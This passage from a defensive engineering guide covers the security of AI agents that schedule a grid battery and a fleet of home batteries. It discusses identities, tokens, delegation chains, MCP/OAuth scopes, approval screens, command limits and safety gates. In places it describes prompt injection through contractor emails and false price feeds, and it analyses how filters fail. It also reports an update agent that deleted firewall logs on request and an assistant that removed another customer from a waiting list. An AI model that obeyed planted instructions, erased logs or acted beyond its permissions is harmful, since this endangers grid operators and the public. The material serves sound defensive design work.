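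CISA's joint guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) tells owners to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, says developers should also give each agent its own keys or certificates. It says operators should keep a register of agents, refuse any agent or key not listed in it, and regularly compare the register with the agents actually running.

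The example operator needs at least three such identities, one each for the forecasting program, the scheduling AI, and a language-model assistant that answers staff questions and drafts plans. The scheduling AI could have two, one for the grid battery and one for the homes. Someone who stole one key could then move 100 MW or 200 MW, but not all 300 MW. This works only if the two keys are on separate machines, since an intruder on a shared machine could use both.

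### Tokens that expire

A certificate may identify a program for a year or more, but the program's permissions can expire much sooner. The AI uses its certificate to log in to an authorisation server, which returns an access token. This is a small signed file that lists what the AI may do, which system may accept the token, and when it expires.

Suppose each token lasts 15 minutes and the scheduling AI fetches a new one every five. A thief who copies the current token can use it for 10 to 15 minutes, whereas a stolen password might work for months. At 300 MW, the thief could move up to 75 MWh in that time. If the authorisation server fails, the AI can continue for at least ten minutes. A two-minute token would give a thief less time, but a routine restart of the server could then put both assets into their fallback state.

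Short token lifetimes do little to protect against a sudden reversal, which takes only one command. They also fail if a thief has the AI's private key and can request new tokens, so that key should be stored in hardware. Many systems use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The operator can instead bind each token to the AI's certificate, so that a copied token is useless without the private key.

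The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and a fresh credential for each high-impact action. Long-running agents often use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. A stolen refresh token is about as useful to an attacker as a stolen password, so the operator should protect it like a private key.

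### Recording who delegated each task

The AI's own identity shows which program acted, but not who asked it to. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to plan for a hot evening, and the assistant asks the scheduling AI for a new schedule. If the scheduling AI treats this like any other request, it may send the resulting setpoints straight to the batteries. The assistant, which isn't allowed to send setpoints, has then sent them through a program with more permissions.

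To prevent this, the operator can limit each task to the permissions that everyone in the chain has:

permissions for the task = P(engineer) ∩ P(assistant) ∩ P(scheduling AI)

The assistant may only propose setpoints, so for this task the scheduling AI may only propose them too. Each step in the chain leaves a record of who delegated the task, who received it, what the task is, which permissions go with it, when they expire, and which earlier record it follows from. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this a recorded grant chain, and wants operators to stop agents from delegating without one or from changing their own privileges.

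Nobody requests each routine setpoint individually, so the chain of authorization for routine setpoints starts with a standing approval. The head of operations might sign one every month, specifying the assets and the range within which the AI may act.

Standards for AI agent identity are still at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to test how existing identity standards can link an agent's actions to a person. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and leave the question open. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Because it is only a draft, a buyer should be wary if a vendor cites it to claim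 that a product complies with a NIST standard for agent identity.

Permissions are easier to limit for an AI that schedules an energy asset than for the office agents NIST has in mind. The scheduling AI does the same few things every day, so the operator can list them in advance.

### Permissions by role, by condition and by single use

Owners usually write such a list by role. Part 8 of IEC 62351, the security standard for utility protocols, predefines seven roles: viewer, operator, engineer, installer, security administrator, security auditor, and one for managing the roles themselves. An operator can read data and send controls but leaves configuration changes to the engineer. Owners can add their own roles, and the example operator should, because even the standard operator role may include permission to switch a circuit breaker, which a scheduling AI does not need.

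A role grants the same permissions whatever the circumstances. Suppose the grid battery holds 120 MWh at 17:00, and the operator has already sold 100 MWh for the evening. The AI asks to discharge at 40 MW for an hour, which would leave 80 MWh, too little to cover the sale. A role-based check would still allow the request because the AI may send setpoints, whereas a condition-based check that includes the market position would block it.

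Conditions can also depend on the time of day and the state of the asset. For example, a condition can block remote commands while a technician is working on the battery. Booth and colleagues suggest Next Generation Access Control, a standard that represents users, equipment and rules as one connected graph and can change permissions when an event occurs. The data used to check a condition must come from a source the AI cannot alter. If the AI reports how much energy the battery holds, it can satisfy a condition on that amount by reporting a wrong number.

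A single-use token permits one command. It names the exact setpoint and device, and carries the same serial number and expiry time that protect signed commands against replay.

| | By role | By condition | By single-use token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The scheduling AI may send setpoints to the grid battery | It may do so only if enough energy remains for what the operator has sold | It may charge at 80 MW from 18:10 to 18:25, once |
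| In its favour | Simple to check; works on much existing equipment | Catches permitted actions at the wrong time | Leaves a thief almost nothing to reuse |
| Against it | Accepts a harmful command of a permitted kind | Needs reliable data; may refuse good commands | Someone or something has to issue each token |
| Best use | The outer boundary for each program | Routine setpoints | Rare commands with large effects |

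The example operator should use all three. If the AI sends a setpoint to each asset every five minutes, it sends 576 commands a day. Issuing a separate token for each command would require a program, and an intruder would then attack that program instead. A person can issue the tokens for a few exceptional commands a day.

The system should check permissions at every command, not only when the AI starts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can exploit an old, stored "allow" decision. Without a new check, an AI that was approved at the grid battery at 08:00 could still send setpoints at 14:00, even though a technician started work there at 13:30.

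### A permission table for the example operator

| Function | Scheduling AI | Language-model assistant | Who else decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, stored energy, temperatures, alarms | Read | Read | |
| Prices, forecasts, market commitments | Read | Read | |
| Grid battery setpoint within the approved range | Send | Propose | Scheduling AI checks the assistant's proposals |
| Total setpoint for the home fleet within the approved range | Send | Propose | As above |
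| Setpoint for one chosen home | None | None | Support staff, for repairs |
| Setpoint outside the approved range | Propose | None | Duty engineer, with a single-use token |
| Operating limits, such as minimum stored energy | Read | Read | Two engineers |
| Relay and battery protection settings | None | None | Protection engineer, on the maintenance connection |
| Firmware | None | None | Manufacturer and operator, with two signatures |
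| Accounts, keys and this table | None | None | Security administrator |
| Logs | Add entries | Add entries | Auditor reads them; nobody edits them |

The AI sends one power figure for the whole fleet, and a separate program divides it among the homes. An intruder who controls the AI therefore cannot pick 30 homes on one street and raise the voltage there. The AI can no longer favour homes with fuller batteries, but the separate program can.

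The AI cannot read or change the protection settings. CISA and its partners note that engineering data such as logic diagrams and safety information remains useful to attackers for years. The scheduling AI needs only a few values, such as the maximum power, and can get them from the operating limits.

"None" must mean that no connection exists. Instructing the AI not to touch the relays is no substitute, because a misled model may do so anyway. The logs also need a technical barrier. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an update agent with broad access to company devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. If each program sends its log entries to a separate machine that only accepts new entries, the agent cannot delete them.

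### How a broad tool defeats a narrow role

An AI acts through tools, which are functions that other programs offer it. Narrowing an AI's role does little if one of its tools can do almost anything. Suppose the scheduling AI has permission to "set battery power", but the engineer who connected it provided a tool that writes a number to any Modbus register. Modbus equipment stores its settings in up to 65,536 numbered registers, each holding one of 65,536 values, so the tool can send up to about 4.3 billion different commands (65,536²). Some of these change the power, but others may change protection settings.

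A narrower tool would accept only a whole number of megawatts from −100 to 100 for one battery, which leaves 201 possible orders. An intruder could still choose a harmful one, but an engineer can work out the effect of each order in advance.

The AI's real permissions are thus everything its tools can do, whatever its role is called. Tools that run program code, query a database with write access or operate a web browser are especially broad. An assistant that can click through the manufacturer's website while an engineer is logged in has all the engineer's rights there. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that rules about clicks and keystrokes make little sense for such an agent, because a click has no fixed meaning. Rules need to apply where the action is recognisable, which in an energy system is at the setpoint.

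*Grid-Orch*, the research agent from Oak Ridge, applies this principle. Liu and colleagues call the boundary around its 36 tools a "capability firewall" because the model cannot run its own code on the simulator. Grid-Orch also has fixed workflows, in which the model chooses the procedure and ordinary software carries out the steps in order. This would suit a task such as restarting a battery after a fault. But the same server offers both the tools that read the grid model and those that change it, which is harmless in a simulator. For live equipment, the example operator should put the reading and writing tools on separate servers that require different tokens.

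Excessive permissions can cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia booked its user into gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this and the assistant could not undo it, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). If the booking system had let the assistant change only its own user's bookings, the other customer would have kept their place on the list.

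### How the Model Context Protocol and OAuth handle permissions

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI to other software. Its software kits get more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP handles permissions with OAuth, an older standard for issuing access tokens. An OAuth token lists scopes, which are named permissions such as "read measurements".

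Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure, which for the example operator's assistant would look like this:

1. The assistant calls a tool without a token. The tool server refuses and names the scope it requires.
2. The assistant's software asks the authorisation server for a token with that scope, and states which tool server it is for.
3. The authorisation server asks a member of staff to approve, if its rules require this.
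4. The assistant's software repeats the call with the token, and includes the token in every later call.
5. The tool server checks that the token names it as the recipient, has not expired and contains the right scope.

The fifth step prevents a token for the weather service from working on the battery. MCP also forbids a tool server from passing the assistant's token on to another system. Its *Security Best Practices* explains that doing so could make the second system's log show the wrong sender, and could let the token bypass checks such as limits on the number of requests.

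These are sound rules, but authorisation is optional in MCP. A tool server on the same computer as the agent usually takes its credentials from that computer's settings. An owner who buys an "MCP-compatible" battery controller should therefore ask whether it requires a token. MCP also lets a tool server label a tool as read-only, but the label is only the server's own description, and nothing enforces it.

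Scopes can accumulate as well. When an agent needs an additional permission, MCP recommends that it request the new scope along with every scope it has already requested, so that it keeps the access it still needs. Suppose the assistant reads measurements in the morning and proposes a schedule at noon. At 15:00 an engineer lets it correct one operating limit. Its new token contains all three scopes, and every later request for more permissions includes them. If the assistant is misled that evening, it could still change operating limits. The authorisation server can prevent this by refusing any scope outside the permission table, whoever approves it. The 15:00 correction should have used a single-use token, or the engineer could have made it by hand.

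If a tool server does not specify which scope it needs, the agent requests every scope the server lists. In MCP, that list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but each server's developer is responsible for keeping it short. Scopes are also coarse. A "send setpoints" scope does not specify how many megawatts or at what time, so the tool server has to check both itself.

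The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol lets a tool server pause a call to ask for more information, such as a confirmation. The agent's software then sends the original call again with the answer attached (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The tool server cannot tell from the answer whether a person or the AI gave it. For a command that needs approval, the approver's signature should therefore reach the site controller through a channel the AI does not control.

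Repeating a call can also repeat its effect. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes US National Security Agency guidance that MCP does not itself ensure that a repeated call has the same effect as a single one. If the command is "discharge 20 MW more", two copies add 40 MW. "Discharge at 20 MW until 18:05" has the same result however often it arrives, so the operator should allow only commands like this one.

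Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes introduce no fundamentally new concepts, but clarify how established OAuth practice applies to agents. The example operator can therefore probably use its existing staff authorisation server, with separate rules for programs.

### Takeover without stolen credentials

None of these checks stops an outsider who misleads the authorised AI instead of stealing its credential. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a trusted program (the deputy) into using rights the outsider lacks.

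The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that handles a company's purchasing. To save effort, the company grants it broad access to payments, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out these actions.

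At the example operator, the assistant reads contractor emails, fault reports and weather pages. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can place instructions there. The scheduling AI reads no text, so an outsider would have to feed it false prices or measurements instead.

Filtering what the AI reads is a common and useful defence. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it but says that controls on inputs only "partially mitigate" the risk. Suppose a filter stops 99% of planted instructions. If an attacker tries 100 different texts, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. After 300 attempts it is 95%. Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each failure. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that any defence that depends on a model's judgement has the same weakness, because nobody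 can prove that a language model will always apply a rule, and attackers can search systematically for the inputs on which it fails.

Filters also can't easily distinguish which instructions to remove, because an agent has to follow some of those it reads, such as a tool's manual or a colleague's note that a fault report depends on another one. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to software that loads new code while it is running. Web browsers do this fairly safely because they track where each script came from and confine it, but agents usually lack reliable information about where an instruction came from. A false measurement contains no instruction to remove, just a plausible number, so the operator can detect it only by comparing it with an independent source, as in Xia's simulation with separate electricity meters.

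Narrow permissions help because they apply even when the AI has been fooled. A planted email can at worst make the example operator's assistant propose a bad schedule, which the scheduling AI then checks against prices and stored energy. The same email would be far more dangerous if the assistant could send setpoints. A program that reads text from outsiders should therefore not be allowed to send commands. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on real AI agents and found that at least four involved a breach of least privilege.

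In some designs, the agent first writes its whole plan as a short program. Ordinary software can then trace where each piece of data would go and stop the plan if, for example, text from an email would determine a setpoint. Such tracing depends on tools with a clear meaning, which is another reason to avoid general-purpose tools.

Permissions do not prevent misuse of the actions they allow. An outsider who feeds the scheduling AI a false price can still make it empty the battery in the afternoon, within the approved range, leaving the operator with nothing to sell that evening. Conditions on stored energy prevent some of this, and a safety gate outside the AI can check the physical effect of the commands that are still allowed.

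### What the agencies actually recommend

CISA and its partners strongly warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, though their December 2025 guidance is voluntary. They define safety as physical safety, meaning the protection of people and property. Judging whether a battery's cells are cool enough to keep operating is clearly a safety decision, but choosing whether to sell power at 18:00 usually is not. An operator could therefore let a language model choose the schedule without going against this particular warning.

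The stricter guidance of May 2026 advises organisations to use agents based on language models only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Controlling 300 MW is plainly not low-risk on the Irish grid, where a full reversal could exhaust the reserves, and it is unlikely to be low-risk elsewhere. The permission table follows this advice by letting the assistant read and propose, while an optimiser sends the setpoints.

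The 2025 advice to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop is consistent with letting an AI act alone within an approved range and ask for permission outside it, provided the range is narrow enough. A person does not have to approve every command. The summary of NSA (2025) calls for a human in the loop for "critical decisions". The full text recommends caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before anyone notices, and suggests thresholds at which a person has to step in.

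The agencies advise moving data out of OT "without granting persistent inbound access", but that advice doesn't cover how an AI's commands should come back in. The example operator's site controller fetches them over its own outbound connection. It must also check them against the permission table itself, because an intruder in the operator's servers could alter any check done there.

### Human approval as a safeguard

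The permission table sends unusual commands to the duty engineer. This helps only if the engineer can recognise a bad one. Suppose the AI asks to charge the grid battery during the evening peak. The approval screen could show:

| What the approver sees | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact command | Charge the grid battery at 80 MW from 18:10 to 18:25 |
| Present state | Discharging at 60 MW, with 110 MWh in store |
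| Change for the grid | 140 MW less supply |
| Predicted result | 130 MWh in store at 18:25 instead of 95 MWh; 15 MWh of sold energy not delivered |
| Who asked | Scheduling AI, under the head of operations' approval for this month |
| Outside information used | One price feed, which differs from the second feed by 40% |
| If nobody answers | The request lapses at 18:09 and the battery keeps to its schedule |

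A separate program should fill in this screen from the command itself, the meters and the delegation record. If the AI writes the summary and has been misled, it may describe a harmful command as routine. The engineer's approval produces a single-use token for exactly the command on the screen, so nobody can change the 80 MW afterwards.

The system's designers should decide which commands need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against leaving this decision to the agent, which might classify a risky action as harmless. It also suggests having several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and requiring a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. But agents that use the same model and read the same false data will often make the same mistake, so their agreement may be weak evidence that an action is safe.

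The number of commands is the greater problem. If an engineer had to approve all 576 daily setpoints and took a minute over each, the work would take 9.6 hours a day. People with that workload start to approve commands without reading them. The operator could have software flag suspicious commands, but harmful commands are rare, so most warnings will be false. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful, and the software flags 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. The engineer then sees nearly 12 warnings a day, of which only about one in 210 is real, or one every 18 days. Few people would keep giving each warning their full attention at that rate.

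CISA and its partners recommend comparing false alarms with true ones. They warn that false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it. An engineer who has not planned a battery's schedule by hand for a year may no longer notice when a proposed schedule is odd. Attackers can also target the approver. The human user was a weak link in two of the 11 attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examined.

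The operator can measure how often its approvers miss harmful requests by occasionally inserting a test request that can't reach the equipment. If an engineer rejects all 20 such tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If the engineer approves several of them, the operator should first reduce the number of requests, for example by adjusting the approved range so that ordinary schedules no longer need approval. With five requests a day, the engineer has time to check the second price feed.

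## Limiting what an accepted command can do

Suppose every earlier check has failed, and the example operator's site controller receives a genuine, authorised command to charge at 100 MW at 18:00 because an intruder has the scheduling AI's private key or a false price has misled the AI. The harm then depends on command limits, which restrict the size, speed, duration and timing of commands. A device or program outside the AI enforces these limits on every sender, so they also catch an engineer's typing error.

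### Five limits

The table gives example limits for the grid battery, which an owner would adjust to the site's contracts and the local grid.

| Limit | Possible setting | Harm it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Charge at no more than 20 MW from 17:00 to 21:00 | A full reversal during the evening peak | Very little |
| Rate of change | 10 MW per minute | A sudden imbalance on the grid | Slower reaction to price spikes |
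| Stored energy | At least 150 MWh until 17:00 | An empty battery before the peak | Some afternoon sales |
| Reversals | Four a day, at least 30 minutes apart | Wear and repeated swings | Some short trades |
| Scheduling ahead | Start within 30 minutes, last at most 30 minutes | Commands that continue after the intruder has lost access | Lost income in a long network outage |

The grid battery's rating caps its power at 100 MW, but the operator can set a much lower cap for the hours when a command could do most harm. An optimiser seldom buys power in the evening, when it is expensive, so a 20 MW cap on evening charging costs little. It reduces the battery's largest possible swing from 200 to 120 MW. If each home battery is also limited to charging at 1 kW in those hours, the fleet's largest swing falls from 400 to 240 MW. Together, the two caps reduce the worst evening reversal from 600 to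 360 MW. Because the caps depend on the time of day, the devices need a clock that an intruder cannot reset.

With a ramp limit of 10 MW per minute, the grid battery takes 20 minutes to go from full discharge to full charge. The site controller should apply this limit to the site's measured output. If it only compared each command with the previous one, a rapid series of small steps could exceed the limit.

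For stored energy, the site controller accepts a discharge command of power p and length Δt only if

E − p × Δt ≥ Emin

where E is the energy in store and Emin is the minimum for that time of day. Suppose the battery holds 170 MWh at 16:30 and the minimum is 150 MWh. Discharging at 100 MW for 15 minutes would take out 25 MWh and leave 145 MWh, so the controller refuses. It would accept 60 MW, which leaves 155 MWh. The reading of E should come directly from the battery management system, not from the AI. A minimum cannot refill a battery that nobody charged at noon, so the operator also needs an alarm if the battery is still low at 15:00.

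The limit on reversals is more useful against slow cycling than against fast oscillations, which the rate limit already suppresses. The power swings before the Iberian blackout repeated every 1.7 seconds (0.6 Hz). In half that time, a battery limited to 10 MW per minute can change its output by only 0.14 MW. For slow cycling, a limit of four reversals a day reduces the number of full cycles the battery can complete from six to two. But an intruder could use up the day's allowance and leave the battery charging when the operator wants it to discharge. The controller should therefore always accept a command that brings the power closer to zero.

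The limit on scheduling ahead exists because many devices store commands for later. The Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group's *CSIP Implementation Guide* (2018), which explains how Californian utilities use the IEEE 2030.5 protocol, requires storage for at least 24 scheduled commands per device. Each command has a start time, a value and a duration, which can be effectively endless. A device that loses its connection must still complete its stored commands. A battery holding 24 consecutive one-hour commands from an intruder would therefore keep following them for a whole day after the operator cut the connection. The limits in the table would reduce this to an hour at most.

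### The fallback state

When a command expires without a valid replacement, the equipment enters its fallback state. For the grid battery, holding the last setpoint would be dangerous, since it might be "charge at 100 MW". Stopping immediately could remove 100 MW of supply from the grid if the battery is discharging. A better fallback is to move to zero at 10 MW per minute, which takes ten minutes from full power. Home batteries can go back to storing their household's solar power and covering its evening use.

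IEEE 2030.5 calls this state the default control. It applies whenever no scheduled command is active, including after a device has lost its connection and worked through its stored commands. DEIP's *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (2025) describes the Australian version, which a network of government agencies, market bodies and energy companies developed. It adds several rules:

- A device must not jump to its default when it loses contact, because households with unreliable internet could then cause large swings in power. It has to complete the active command and then change gradually.
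- If nobody has set another rate, the power changes by 16.67% of the device's rating per minute, so it takes six minutes to go from full power to zero.
- Utilities should make scheduled commands taper towards the default, so that a widespread internet failure does not end in a sudden step.
- After losing its mains supply, a device deletes its stored commands, returns to the default and asks the server for new instructions.

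The operator has to assume that all its homes may enter the fallback state together, because an internet failure or an intruder could disconnect them all. If 40,000 home batteries are discharging at 5 kW and all return to zero at the Australian rate, the grid loses 33 MW per minute for six minutes, which is far easier to replace than 200 MW at once.

The default control is vulnerable because the server can change it through the same channel as ordinary commands. According to the Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group, a new default takes effect immediately and has no end date, and devices send no status reports about it. In the Australian version, a default from the server also overrides the site's fixed limits. If an intruder has replaced the default with a harmful one, disconnecting the homes no longer makes them safe.

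The rate of change has the same problem. Its setting is part of the default control, and in Australia a command may also specify its own transition time. In one of DEIP's examples, a command with a 60-second transition time raises a site's limit from 1.5 to 10 kW.

The example operator should therefore have each home gateway store a fallback and a maximum rate that nobody can change without two signatures. The operator should also read back the defaults from all its devices every day and compare them with its own records. The SunSpec Alliance's *IEEE 2030.5 CSIP Sub-Profiles Library* (2026) reports that an IEEE working group is revising the profile, so buyers should check which version a product follows.

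### Enforcing limits below the compromised layer

A limit works only if the intruder cannot change or bypass it, so it has to sit closer to the equipment than the system the intruder controls.

| If an intruder controls | Limits for the grid battery must be in | Limits for the homes must be in |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Energy management system or site controller | The program that divides power among the homes, or the gateways |
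| The operator's servers | Site controller | Home gateways |
| The site controller or the gateways | Inverters, battery management system, relays | Inverters and battery management systems |
| The manufacturer's update service | Relays and breakers from another manufacturer | The household's circuit breaker |

The limits are cruder towards the bottom of the table. A household circuit breaker is there to protect the wiring, so it would let a 5 kW battery charge at full power all evening. The homes therefore have almost no useful limit if an attacker takes over the manufacturer's update service, and the operator depends on its right to approve updates.

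Since no home gateway can check the fleet's total power, the operator has to divide that total in advance. If the grid can bear 40 MW of evening charging from a fleet of 40,000 gateways, each gateway gets a limit of 1 kW. Some capacity is wasted when some homes' batteries are full and others could charge faster, but the limit still holds if someone takes over the operator's servers.

The network company can provide a limit from outside the operator's systems. In Australia, network companies send homes "dynamic operating envelopes", which DEIP describes as flexible limits on how much a site may import or export, adjusted to the state of the grid. A gateway can obey the stricter of the operator's limit and the network company's. An intruder would then have to take over both companies' servers to raise the limit that the gateway obeys.

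Owners also have to restrict who can change a limit, including over the maintenance connection. At the grid battery, a key switch on the controller can block all changes to limits until a technician turns it. Technicians can't visit 40,000 homes to turn a key, so the operator has to rely on the two signatures there.

Hard-wired protection, the lowest layer, works without software or a network. In a battery container, for example, a temperature switch can interrupt the current that holds the main contactor closed, so that the contactor opens if the container gets too hot, whatever command the site controller sends. Fuses and emergency stop buttons also work independently of the control channel.

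A relay at the grid connection can also limit the power. If the operator never needs to charge faster than 60 MW, the relay can open the breaker when the site draws more than 65 MW for several seconds. A full charge then takes 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of two hours. The relay should be the last resort, because opening the breaker suddenly changes the power flow. If the breaker opened by mistake while the battery was discharging, the grid would lose up to 100 MW at once.

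Modern relays are small computers, and the attackers in Poland disabled two of them. The operator should count a relay as hard-wired protection only if a physical switch or the lack of a network connection prevents remote changes to its settings.

In December 2025 the British government published a draft of the *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* for consultation. It would require home batteries, car chargers and electric heating to override any signal that endangers people or property. The draft leaves the method to the manufacturer, so a buyer should ask whether the protection would still work after a malicious firmware update. If it is implemented only in software, it probably would not.

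### How much power could move in three minutes

The operator can estimate the effect of its limits by calculating how much power would move before it regained control. The calculation starts with the full reversal, which would move up to 600 MW at once without limits. For simplicity, it initially excludes the evening caps on charging.

**Dividing the fleet.** The operator splits the 40,000 homes into eight groups of 5,000, each with 25 MW of batteries. Each group has its own credential, stored on its own machine. Someone who steals one credential can switch 25 MW from discharging to charging, a swing of 50 MW instead of the 400 MW possible with the whole fleet.

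Each group should include homes from every district. If all 5,000 homes in a group were near one substation, the whole 50 MW swing would fall on it. If they were spread evenly over eight districts, the swing would be about 6 MW in each. The operator may still want to command one district separately when a line is out of service. The Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group allows a device to belong to as many as 15 groups, so the operator can also group the same homes by district.

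**Slowing the grid battery.** At 10 MW per minute, the site's power changes by 30 MW in three minutes.

Each home gateway waits a random time between 0 and 10 minutes before changing the battery's power. After three minutes, about 30% of the homes have started, which accounts for about 120 MW of the 400 MW swing. With so many homes, chance hardly affects this figure; the standard deviation is about 92 homes, or less than 1 MW.

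If the intruder has stolen every credential and the operator regains control after three minutes, about 30 + 120 = 150 MW has moved, a quarter of the swing without limits. For any time t in minutes, the total is:

moved power = min(10t, 200) + 400 × min(t / 10, 1) MW

| Control regained after | Grid battery | Homes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 MW | 40 MW | 50 MW |
| 3 minutes | 30 MW | 120 MW | 150 MW |
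| 5 minutes | 50 MW | 200 MW | 250 MW |
| 10 minutes | 100 MW | 400 MW | 500 MW |
| 20 minutes | 200 MW | 400 MW | 600 MW |

The limits mainly give the operator more time. The island of Ireland plans for a sudden loss of about 500 MW, and the operator there would have ten minutes before the total reached that size. Because the loss would be gradual, other power stations could replace much of the missing power as it grew. With the evening caps on charging, the homes' share after three minutes falls to 72 MW and the total to 102 MW.

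The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* already require private car chargers in Britain to wait, by default, for a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their charging rate. Chargers must also be capable of random delays of up to 1,800 seconds. If the example operator used the longer limit, only 40 MW of the homes' swing would happen in the first three minutes.

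The delay rule is useful even without an attacker. The UK Government's *SSES 2024 consultation first phase regulations analytical annex* (2024) warns that demand could jump suddenly if many appliances switch together, for instance when a cheap tariff begins. The draft regulations would extend the delay to home batteries from 31 December 2027, according to the consultation document for the UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025).

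### What would break these figures

Each figure in the calculation depends on an assumption that the operator can check.

| Figure | What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW for one stolen credential | The thief has the credential of one home group only | All eight groups swing by 400 MW; the grid battery's credential gives access to a 200 MW swing |
| 30 MW from the grid battery | The site controller enforces the rate, and the intruder cannot change it | Up to 200 MW moves at once |
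| 120 MW from the homes | Every gateway waits, and nobody can remotely shorten the delay | Up to 400 MW moves within seconds |
| 150 MW in total | The operator stops all the equipment after three minutes | Another 50 MW moves each minute until the tenth |

The 50 MW figure is the least reliable. If one server stores all eight credentials, an intruder on that server can control the whole fleet. Separate credentials also don't protect against a false price feed, because the AI would send the same harmful order to all eight groups. The manufacturer's cloud bypasses the groups. Dividing the fleet is still worthwhile because it limits the damage from a single stolen key, but the operator shouldn't treat 50 MW as its worst case.

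The British rule would not guarantee the 120 MW. A charger's owner can cancel the delay, and someone with remote access can change its maximum length. If owners in 10% of the example operator's homes had cancelled the delay, 40 MW would move at once, and the total after three minutes would be 148 MW.

The rule also exempts a charger while it provides "response" services to the grid, which the UK Government's draft defines as services that a load controller directly controls. A load controller is a company that, like the example operator, sends commands to other people's appliances. The legal delay would therefore probably not apply to the operator's own commands, which are the ones an intruder would imitate. A separate consultation under the UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* proposes to license load controllers, but a licence does not delay a command sent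 with a stolen credential, so the operator has to put its own delay in the gateways and lock it.

Homes may also keep following a harmful command after the operator has stopped the intruder. Under the Californian guide, a device that communicates directly with the utility checks for new instructions every ten minutes by default. If a harmful command is already stored in every home and the operator cancels it three minutes after it takes effect, the cancellation reaches the homes gradually over the next ten minutes. Meanwhile, others start charging as their random delays end. The share of homes charging t minutes after the command takes effect is then t/10 × (13 − t)/10, which peaks at 42% after six and a half minutes. The resulting swing is about 170 MW, instead of the 120 MW it would be if every home received the cancellation immediately. A permanent connection through which the operator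 can cancel commands immediately would avoid this increase.

Combining the random delay with a gradual change in each home reduces the swing much more than the delay alone. If every home battery changed its power by no more than 16.67% of its rating per minute, each would take 12 minutes to reverse fully once it had started. After three minutes, the homes together would have moved by only 15 MW, and all of the operator's assets by 45 MW. The Australian default rate shows that inverters can limit their rate of change in this way, but the operator has to ensure that a command cannot override the limit.

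### Safety gates

Fixed limits do not adjust to the current state of the grid. Charging at 60 MW may be harmless on most days but overload a line when a neighbouring one is out of service. A safety gate can account for such conditions because it simulates each command before releasing it.

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a gate for commands from language-model agents. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, and each of its commands goes to the gate, which applies a two-part rule:

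release command a only if a is well formed and f(x, a) is in S

Here x is the present state of the grid, f(x, a) is the state a simulation predicts after command a, and S is the set of safe states. In a safe state, the grid has not split into separate parts, no line carries more than its rating, every generator is within its range, and deliberately disconnected demand stays below a set amount. If a command fails this check, the gate leaves the equipment unchanged, lists the limits the command would have violated, and refers the command to a person or a separately certified controller.

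The rule guarantees safety only if every command passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the prediction is correct. The operator can ensure the first two conditions by closing other routes and restricting permissions, but can't guarantee the third because no simulation matches a real grid exactly.

Rafy tested the gate on a small simulated grid with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines. In 500 simulated attack trials, the command source proposed 421 unsafe commands. Without the gate, all 421 went through. A format check stopped none, because all were correctly formatted. A filter for suspicious text let through 210, and the gate let through none.

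The commands came from a random generator that Rafy set to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, so the 421 is not evidence of how often an attacker could fool a real language model. The zero mainly confirms that the program follows its own rule, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the gate.

In the more informative test, the gate used a wrong model. When the lines could carry 20% less than the gate assumed, it released 30% of the unsafe commands. With a 5% error, it released 10%. For example, if the model rates a line at 100 MW but the line can carry only 80 MW, the gate will pass a command that raises the flow to 90 MW, which overloads the line. With errors of up to 20% in the measured demand, the gate released only about 6% of unsafe commands, because errors at different places partly cancel out.

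An owner can compensate by setting the gate's ratings below the documented ones, but the gate will then reject some safe commands. The checks are probably fast enough for setpoints, since 95% of them took less than half a millisecond, although a real grid has far more than the 14 nodes tested.

Rafy's gate checks one command at a time, so it could approve a series of commands that are each harmless but together drain or wear out a battery. The fixed limits on stored energy and reversals guard against this. The gate also does not calculate voltage or rapid changes in frequency. For the homes, voltage is often the first limit a command would violate, so a gate for the fleet needs a more detailed simulation.

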